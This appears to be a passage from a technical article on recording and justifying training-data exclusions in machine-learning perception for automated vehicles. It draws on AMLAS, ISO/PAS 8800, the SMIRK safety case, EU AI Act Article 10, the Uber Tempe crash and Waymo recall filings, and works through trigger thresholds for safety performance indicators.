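A dataset can fall short of a listed requirement without the record showing it. In the traffic-sign example, Hawkins requires an equal number of samples of each sign in the Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016, the British rules on road signs, which define far more signs than the 43 classes in the German collection. Hawkins describes removing signs that do not apply in the UK and some of the many speed-limit samples, but neither step adds British signs that Germany lacks, and the example does not justify their absence.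 This is a teaching example, but a real team could easily fix the imbalance it noticed and overlook the larger gap left by the missing signs.

AMLAS also requires developers to record assumptions about the environment and to check during operation that they still hold. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector meant only for daylight, in a car that measures the light level and hands control to the driver when the light is too low. This works because the light measurement does not depend on the pedestrian detector. For turned arrows, the vehicle could compare the classifier's answer with the map. The predicted mistake, reading a turned keep-left sign as "keep right", belongs in another document, the erroneous behaviour log, so that engineers can design a response to it.

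### The duty to tell the vehicle's developers

The team that builds the classifier can't write the map check itself, so it has to report the exclusion to the people who can. As Hawkins explains, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developers of an AI system to tell the developers of the "encompassing system" (here, the rest of the vehicle) when the AI system does not fully conform to its safety requirements, or when it fulfils them for only a limited part of its input space.

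Narrowing a requirement is itself a reason to report, so a team does not avoid the duty by rewording. If the requirement for arrow signs stops at 20 degrees, the classifier may meet it everywhere it applies, but the input space still includes every sign that the vehicle may encounter. The standard's stated aim is to pass on the AI system's limitations over that whole space.

The standard expects a list of known insufficiencies, each with the part of the input space it affects. The description should be in terms that the vehicle's engineers can act on. For example, an engineer who has to decide when the vehicle should slow down in fog needs the model's limit in metres of visibility, not as 0.5 on Hawkins's haze scale. For turned arrows, a useful report would cover four points:

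- which signs are affected, and from what angle;
- what the classifier reports instead, and how often;
- whether the mistake lasts for the whole approach;
- whether any alarm goes off.

The vehicle's engineers might otherwise assume that existing checks cover the problem. In Hawkins's design, a program prepares each image before the object detector receives it and can reject images that are too dark or noisy. Rejecting an image may put the vehicle into a safe state. A sharp, well-lit picture of a turned keep-left sign would pass those checks. The engineers need to know this before they decide to rely on the map, and the record should also include their reply. Without that reply, the classifier team has reported a danger but can't show that anyone has dealt with it.

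### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies seldom publish their safety cases, so there are few complete examples of how a team records what it left out. Borg and colleagues published one for SMIRK, their simulated pedestrian-braking system, which only brakes while a human driver does the rest of the driving. They followed AMLAS and produced all 34 of its documents.

A radar looks for objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of simple rules rejects physical impossibilities such as flying pedestrians. The car brakes only if all these checks support braking.

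Borg and colleagues kept the ODD tiny so that they could finish the safety case. It covers driving at up to 70 km/h on single-lane asphalt roads through open green fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

The SMIRK safety case gives heavy snowfall as an example of a condition that the training data will not cover. This is a limit on the operational design domain (ODD), and a driver can at least see that it is snowing. But the published sequence of steps includes nothing that switches SMIRK off in snow. If the neural network fails to detect a pedestrian in a snowy image, the sequence ends and the autoencoder never checks whether the image is out of distribution (OOD). The OOD check can therefore prevent needless braking, but it can't make SMIRK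 brake for a pedestrian the network has missed.

The limit of one pedestrian is harder to defend outside a simulator. Under one data requirement, every image with a pedestrian must contain exactly one, which matches the ODD. On a real road, nobody can stop a second person from stepping out, so the limit would be a deliberate exclusion and not part of the ODD. The software also relies on this limit. Because only one object can appear, once the autoencoder rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter. If somebody later widened the ODD to two people without changing this rule, SMIRK might reject a traffic cone and then ignore a pedestrian who walked out from behind it. A record of the exclusion should therefore list the design decisions that rely on it.

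SMIRK also has an exclusion much like the rotated sign. Hawkins and colleagues' example requirement is to identify a person in any pose. Borg and colleagues changed this to any upright pose and state that SMIRK is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road. Someone who has collapsed could plausibly be lying on a rural road in clear weather, and the paper gives no reason for excluding them.

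#### Which dataset has the gap

The simulator supplied eight human figures, which Borg and colleagues divided among the datasets. The training data contain two men and a woman. The only child, a boy, and the only construction worker appear solely in the verification data. Borg and colleagues kept the figures separate because the pictures vary so little that repeating a figure across datasets would have made the tests too easy.

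The boy is a good test of an exclusion because SMIRK was never trained on children. It still detected him in 99.4% of the images taken within 80 metres, but in only 76% of those taken from farther away, where the requirements no longer applied.

The data summary is easy to misread, however. A table compares the dataset with Swedish accident figures and gives the share of children as 12.5%, close to their 12% share of pedestrian deaths. That figure is correct for the whole dataset, but the training data contains no children. An assessor who read only that table would probably assume the model was trained on pictures of children.

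#### What the detector cost

Without the autoencoder, SMIRK produced too many false detections. The limit was 0.1 per 100 images within 80 metres, and the verification data gave 0.21. With the autoencoder, the rate fell to 0.015, and the autoencoder rejected every cube and pyramid in that range. But the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972. Breaking down the misses at all distances shows whom the autoencoder rejected:

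| Figure in the verification data (about 69,300 images each) | Missed without the autoencoder | Missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses. The neural network had recognised him correctly in these pictures, but the autoencoder then rejected him, presumably because nobody in the training data was dressed like him. After a rejection, SMIRK does not brake and leaves the driver in control.

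SMIRK still met its requirement, missing pedestrians in 3.2% of images within 50 metres against a limit of 7%. It also braked in all 25 scripted driving tests with pedestrians, four of them with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. But each rejection is more serious because a rejected object stays rejected. The autoencoder discarded about 3.7% of the worker's images. If the rejections were independent, 31% of encounters lasting ten frames would include at least one. The true figure is probably lower because rejections probably cluster, but how much lower can't be calculated from the average per image.

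Borg and colleagues also found that the autoencoder worked badly at close range, where they had little training data. They compared its results with no minimum distance and with minimums of 10, 20 and 30 metres, then excluded anything closer than 10 metres from the OOD check. Their erroneous behaviour log records this exclusion, along with the plots and the likely cause of the poor performance.

One tested version of the autoencoder took the whole camera image as input. It seemed promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not distinguish pedestrians from the simple shapes. The final version uses only the area around the detected object. It rejects the shapes better but is probably worse at detecting that the car has left its operational design domain (ODD).

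#### Negative examples in a simulator

A detector also has to learn what is not a pedestrian, which Borg and colleagues list among their main lessons. The background of real footage contains thousands of unplanned negative examples, such as dogs, postboxes and bin bags. In the simulator, objects appear only if someone scripts them, and the scenes hardly varied apart from moving clouds.

About 2% of the images in Borg and colleagues' training data had no pedestrians. Most of these showed empty roads, and 0.23% of all training images showed a cylinder. Even this small number was essential for the network to learn to tell people from simple shapes. On the internal test data, the network alone still mistook some cones and spheres for pedestrians. Borg and colleagues conclude that how to specify negative examples for simulated data remains an open question.

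When a team trains a classifier only on simulated scenes, its record of exclusions is more informative if it lists what the data include, because everything the team did not script is missing. For simulated traffic signs, the missing negatives might include round shop logos, advertisements and the backs of other signs. A team that uses real photographs can instead list the variations it left out, trusting that the backgrounds cover many others.

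### A sample record

The record below is invented, including every number and date. It assumes a requirement for arrow signs modelled on the one for stop signs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Variation and bounds | Keep-left and keep-right signs turned more than 20 degrees in their own plane, measured from the vertical |
| Missing from | Training data and internal test data. The verification data contain 48 photographs |
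| Reason | After a quarter turn, each sign looks like the other, so training pictures would carry contradictory labels |
| Evidence | A survey of the route in June found two turned signs among 1,140. In 60 approaches on a test track, the classifier reported the opposite side in 41 |
| Affected requirement | "Report the correct side in 95% of frames within 80 metres", now limited to signs turned by up to 20 degrees |
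| Fallback | The vehicle takes the side from the map. It did so correctly in all 60 approaches. With the map entry removed, it passed on the wrong side in 5 of 60, so dispatchers keep vehicles away from unmapped islands |
| Design decisions that rely on it | The 20-degree limit in the rotation program and the rule that the map overrides the classifier at traffic islands |
| Owner | The vehicle safety manager, by name, who can withdraw vehicles from a route |
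| Dates | Decided on 3 March, before data collection. Dispatch rule added on 14 September, after the track tests |
| Reopen if | A survey finds five or more turned signs, the map supplier changes, the fleet takes on a new route, or the developers retrain the classifier |

The limit for reopening the record needs to allow for chance variation in the number of turned signs. If the route has two turned signs on average, a survey will find three or more about a third of the time by chance alone, and five or more only about 5% of the time. With a limit of three, staff would reopen the record so often that they might stop taking it seriously.

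The owner should be someone who can act when a limit is reached, but it may be hard to find someone willing to be named. Borg and colleagues report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. The project largely removed records of who had contributed what, and its members accept that this weakens the work. A company with a product on the road can't do the same, because somebody has to decide what to do when the survey finds a fifth turned sign.

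Part of the record can be automated. SMIRK's developers wrote checks that run whenever new data arrive, for example to catch images that are too dark. If the labels include the angle of each sign, a similar check could reject any training image labelled as an arrow sign and rotated by more than 20 degrees. This would keep the dataset consistent with the record.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The documents described so far come from voluntary guidance and standards. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes some similar legal duties on providers of high-risk AI systems that learn from data. Providers must assess whether the data they need are available and suitable, and state what they assume the data represent. They must also identify gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance with the Act and work out how to address them.

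The Act requires datasets that are relevant and representative enough for the system's intended purpose, with as few errors and omissions as possible. They must also take account of the setting in which people will use the system, as far as that purpose requires. Turned signs occur where a sign-reading vehicle drives, so leaving them out would need an explanation. The Act is weaker than AMLAS in one respect. AMLAS requires a justification for every departure from the data requirements, whereas under the Act a provider might decide that a gap it considers harmless does not prevent compliance and leave it off the list.

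Article 10 does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, which are models that an authority has certified before sale, because only a few of the Act's articles apply to products under the EU's vehicle-approval and vehicle-safety regulations. But the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules under those regulations, so carmakers could later face similar data duties through those rules.

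The dates have also changed under an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately, which include safety components in road traffic management. For AI in products covered by EU safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028. Neither date makes Article 10 directly binding on a type-approved car.

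### Reasons written after the fact

None of these rules guarantees that the recorded reason is the one that led to the exclusion. The AMLAS validation results are especially prone to this problem because a team writes them when the data already exist. By then, explaining why the missing pictures don't matter is much quicker than collecting them, which might take a month.

A reason for an exclusion can still be true if someone thinks of it late. The greater danger is that a team chooses its exclusions after seeing the test results. Suppose a model must classify 95% of test pictures correctly but gets 80 out of 1,000 wrong, so it scores 92% and fails. Fifty of the pictures show turned signs, and these account for 45 of the errors. If the team now excludes turned signs from the test, 35 errors remain in 950 pictures. The score rises to 96.3% and the model passes, although the vehicle will behave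 as it did before.

A reviewer can test a suspicious reason for an exclusion by applying it to things the team did include. If the team recorded that turned stop signs were too rare to collect, but the training data contain hundreds of pictures of an even rarer sign, rarity probably wasn't the real reason. The team may have had pictures of one sign and not of the other.

Borg and colleagues require the data to contain both positive and negative examples, but they say they included this requirement primarily to match earlier work and to answer assessors' questions in advance. They also explain that almost any image of a road meets it, because every part without a pedestrian is a negative example. Meeting the requirement is therefore very weak evidence that the negative examples are varied enough.

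In practice, a team may have no earlier requirement against which to check its data. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) compared AMLAS with the practices of two healthcare AI companies. One company's product helps radiologists decide which patients to recall after a mammogram, and the other's predicts which patients are likely to need unplanned care. Both companies produced much of the content that AMLAS specifies for the scoping stage, though not always as separate documents. But neither explicitly derived its model's safety requirements from those of the wider system, and both relied mostly on performance figures to show that the model was safe.

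The data came from partner healthcare organisations, so patients who had not attended were missing, although nobody had chosen to exclude them. AMLAS's rule about discrepancies would not reveal this gap unless a requirement named those patients. One company also said that engineers want to deploy models and may see safety as extra work that takes them away from their main job. A busy engineer who has to fill in a form at the end of a project will probably write down whatever reason for an exclusion comes to mind, though three-hour interviews with each of two companies can't represent an industry.

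Developers learn about their model's limits from testing, and under ISO/PAS 8800 they are expected to refine the requirements as they learn, so banning late exclusions would not help. The record should show when each change happened and the result that prompted it. In the example above, it would show both the 92% and the 96.3%. The team should also test the narrowed requirement on new verification data, because they used the old pictures to help set the boundary. SMIRK's developers chose the 10-metre limit for their autoencoder using development data, then tested it on figures they had not used to make that choice. They also kept their specifications in a public repository that dates every change, so an outsider can check whether the requirement or the result came first.

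Dates alone are not enough, because a team could protect itself by writing a long, vague list of exclusions before it starts. A prediction is harder to misuse. Before the track tests, the team could write that it expects the vehicle to pass on the wrong side of an unmapped island in at most one of 60 approaches. When the tests show five, the prediction is wrong, and the owner has to change the fallback or keep the vehicles away.

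## Excluded situations that occurred in service

Accident reports and recall filings are the best public evidence of what happens when a vehicle meets a situation its developers left out of the training data. They usually show which part of the software failed, but they seldom list what the data contained. That makes it much harder to tell whether the developers left a situation out on purpose, never thought of it, or covered it and handled it badly.

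### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data.

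The system classed each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. To predict where an object would go, it combined the object's recent track with an assumed goal, such as continuing along the same lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded its track and started a new one.

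| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
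| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The woman was crossing the road throughout, but each time the system changed her class, it erased the track that would have shown this. The "other" label made this worse because the prediction software treated unknown objects as stationary. An "unknown" class is reasonable for some turned signs, but designers who add one also have to decide how the vehicle responds to it.

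NTSB gives two accounts of how the design treated pedestrians away from crossings, and they don't quite match. In the first, the system assigned these pedestrians no goal but could still predict that they would cross, provided it kept classifying them as pedestrians. In the second, it never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk and "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". More training pictures of people away from crossings might help with the classification gap in the second account, but they would not fix the prediction gap in the first, because the system would still assign those people no goal.

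The omission of pedestrians away from crosswalks was probably closer to a deliberate exclusion than to an oversight, because a rule that treats pedestrians near a crosswalk differently from all others suggests that somebody had thought about the others. NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated" risk of the system's limitations, including this one. But NTSB described the software's rules and not its training data, so we can't tell from its description whether the data lacked such pedestrians. The ODD did not exclude them. Uber kept its vehicles off highways and out of heavy rain and snow, but let them drive at night on city streets where anyone could step into the road.

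Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times. By the rule of three, even 50,000 independent trips without such a crash would show only that it happens on fewer than one trip in about 16,700. They would not show how often people cross between junctions unless somebody had counted the crossings.

#### The other failures

The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It expected the operator to take over, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then braking couldn't prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown with 0.2 seconds left. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

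A correct prediction slightly earlier might have let the car stop in time. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, with deceleration increasing at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph stops in about 42 metres. The car was roughly 47 metres from the woman 2.5 seconds before impact, when the system had just classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

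Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber's system disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

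The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. She had looked down towards her phone 23 times in about the last three minutes, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But Uber had delayed the car's braking, kept it from braking hard for an unavoidable collision, and disabled the Volvo system, relying on one person to pay attention to a car that usually drove itself.

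Uber later changed the software to keep an object's track when its class changes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because the claim is Uber's own and its engineers had already studied this case.

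### A pickup truck towed at an angle

In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. It was improperly driving straight along a shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A vehicle operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came up behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

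These details come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a form that manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo attributes the risk to incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. Nothing in the filing suggests that its cars failed to detect the pickup, so it is not clear that better pictures of pickups would have helped.

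The filing has no entry under "Description of the Cause" and no record of whether the developers had covered towed vehicles, or had considered sharply angled ones and decided to leave them out. The developers most likely overlooked the sharply angled ones, since the assumption that a towed vehicle follows its tow truck almost always holds.

The filing defines the situation as one in which the towed vehicle stays at an angle and persistently fails to track behind the truck. This definition is fairly clear, but it gives no number for a "significant" steer angle, so two engineers could disagree about a borderline case.

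Waymo calls such encounters "exceptionally rare". Waymo (2024) reported over 10 million driverless miles by the time of the recall, so two collisions is about 0.2 per million miles. However, both involved the same tow truck, much as a fleet can repeatedly pass the same twisted sign near its depot. Waymo began updating its software just nine days later, but only an immediate warning from the first car to the rest of the fleet could have protected the second.

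### School buses, floods and roadworks in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's later recalls include clearer examples of situations that the developers had covered but the vehicles handled badly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus with flashing lights, then drove on too early. The cars had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. It began causing this behaviour after a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' actions. The system could then wrongly treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car past it. The fault lay in prediction and in how the system ranked two rules.

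Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another case in which detection worked. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, and slowed down but kept going. As an interim remedy, Waymo created a new exclusion, barring its cars from times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads.

This new limit on the ODD works only if weather data and maps give good enough warning of a flood before a car reaches it. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

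The incidents closest to the traffic-sign example happened at roadworks. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. This leaves open whether perception or planning was at fault, and the remedy changed both. The filing doesn't describe the training data, though someone probably thought of closure signs, since they are ordinary equipment at roadworks.

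A collision behind one of two further recalls in November 2026 is harder to classify. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something temporarily hid the officer from view. Officers directing traffic were evidently covered. The car may have failed to retain an instruction it had already recognised, but the public account is too short to be sure.

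### Setting a trigger

Operators should log every known encounter with an excluded input, because waiting for a collision would reveal a failed exclusion too late. Each entry should include the location, the image, the software version, the classifier's output and what the vehicle did. Someone also has to decide in advance how many encounters will be enough to reconsider the exclusion.

UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, gives such counts a formal role. It calls them safety performance indicators (SPIs). An ordinary performance figure, such as miles between interventions, describes how well a vehicle is doing. An SPI tests a particular claim in the safety case and has a threshold, so crossing the threshold puts that claim in doubt. For twisted stop signs, a team might use these invented indicators:

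| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles pass at most 6 twisted stop signs per million miles | Logged encounters per week | 23 or more |
| The vehicle stops at every mapped stop line | Mapped stop lines crossed without stopping | 1 |
| The map shows 95% of the junctions with twisted signs | Twisted signs at unmapped junctions, among the latest 200 found | 16 or more (the claim allows 10) |

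The first threshold assumes a fleet that drives two million miles a week, which was Waymo's mileage according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The calculation goes like this:

1. At 6 encounters per million miles, the fleet expects 12 a week.
2. If encounters are independent, the chance of exactly k in a week is e⁻¹² × 12ᵏ / k!, the Poisson distribution.
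3. Adding up the chances for 23 and above gives 0.3%. A weekly check would therefore raise a false alarm about once in six years.
4. If the true rate doubles to 24 a week, the chance of reaching 23 is about 61% in any one week and 85% within two weeks.

A threshold of 17 would catch the doubling sooner, but it would also cause about five false alarms a year. One twisted sign on a busy route could produce 23 entries, so staff should also count distinct signs. If a single sign accounts for the rise, straightening it may be enough.

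The log can also undermine an exclusion when the situation occurs as often as predicted. In the earlier calculation, driving around to find 200 twisted stop signs would have cost £33.3 million. This fleet would pass that many in about 17 weeks while carrying passengers, and saving the pictures would cost very little, so it would no longer be true that real photographs are impracticable to obtain.

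### Encounters that never enter the log

If the classifier confidently reads a twisted stop sign as "no entry", or the detector draws no box around it, no alarm goes off and the encounter is not logged. The log therefore over-represents the encounters that the vehicle handled best. The number of logged encounters can even fall because the detector has become worse, and this can be mistaken for an improvement.

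If the log records only half of all encounters, the expected count is 6 a week. A doubling of the true rate would raise it to 12, and the count would then have only a 0.3% chance of reaching the threshold of 23 in any given week. The team would need to lower the threshold to 14, which would keep false alarms to about one every five years but give only a 78% chance of detecting a doubling within four weeks.

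The team can estimate how many signs the log misses by comparing it with an independent list. Suppose the log contains 30 different twisted signs from one month, and repair crews straightened 40 on the same roads. If 20 of those 40 are in the log, the log includes about half of all twisted signs, so the true number is about 30 ÷ 0.5 = 60, and about ten were on neither list. The estimate is too low if both lists tend to omit the same signs, such as those on dark or little-used roads.

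Comparing the classifier's output with the map takes less work. Whenever a vehicle passes a mapped stop sign that the classifier didn't report, the software can save the video for a person to check. Many of these mismatches will come from hidden or removed signs. The comparison can't find a twisted sign at an unmapped junction, where the vehicle most needs the classifier, so staff should also review randomly chosen video. If 3 in 10,000 passages involve a twisted sign, they will have to review about 3,300 clips for each one they find.

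Cameras operated by others can also reveal errors that a car does not log. If a car drives on because its software classifies it as blocking a school bus, nothing prompts the software to log an error. School buses in Austin, Texas, have cameras that record vehicles passing their extended stop arms, and the school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. NPR reported that NHTSA considered the likelihood of other earlier incidents "high", given the fleet's mileage and the agency's discussions with Waymo.

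Operators do not use some events even though they must know about them. Traffic Technology Today reported that an empty Waymo car had to be pulled from high water on 4 April 2026, but the chronology in the flood recall begins with an event on 20 April. If the operator had decided in advance that one flooded car would trigger a review, the review would have started 16 days earlier.

### Retraining and renewed assurance

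Once a trigger has reopened an exclusion, the obvious response is to retrain the classifier on the logged pictures. The team should keep some of the pictures out of training as verification data, because the old test results don't apply to the retrained model.

Vardal and colleagues use the term "transfer assurance" for the process of dealing with this. Developers first build the component together with its safety case and its monitors. When a monitor detects a change that invalidates the safety case, they analyse the effect and then respond, for example by updating the component. Such a change could also occur in a hospital, where new imaging equipment might lead a diagnostic model to miss disease or report disease that isn't there.

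After retraining, the team needs to rerun the tests for every exclusion on the complete vehicle, including those unrelated to the retraining, because a change to one part can make another unsafe. In the school-bus recall, the feature for getting out of the way had been present all along, and a change to prediction made it dangerous. Similarly, if a retrained sign classifier becomes more confident about turned arrows, a rule that checks the map only when confidence is low may stop working, even though the rule itself hasn't changed.

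Showing that a fix works takes longer than making it. Waymo finished updating its cars for the school-bus problem on 17 November 2025, 56 days after the first known event. Around then, its cars were committing about 1.5 school-bus violations a week in Austin, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. If the update had changed nothing, there would still be a 22% chance of a week without a violation and about a 5% chance of two in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen by 90%, to 0.15 a week, would take 20 school weeks without a violation.

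Less than three weeks after the update, Waymo said its cars were now better than human drivers in this respect. That claim may have rested on simulation or on data from other cities, but there had not been enough time to confirm it in Austin. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district complained of five violations after a 5 November letter in which Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the new software.

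Later violations had at least partly different causes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The human fallback failed in this case, and retraining the car's software would not stop a person from giving the wrong answer.

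Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations had occurred after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than footage from the buses would be, because a citation requires somebody to see the violation and report it.

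The roadworks problem also came back. Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June 2026, and all of them had the new software by 29 June. In November, three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. CBS News reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work.
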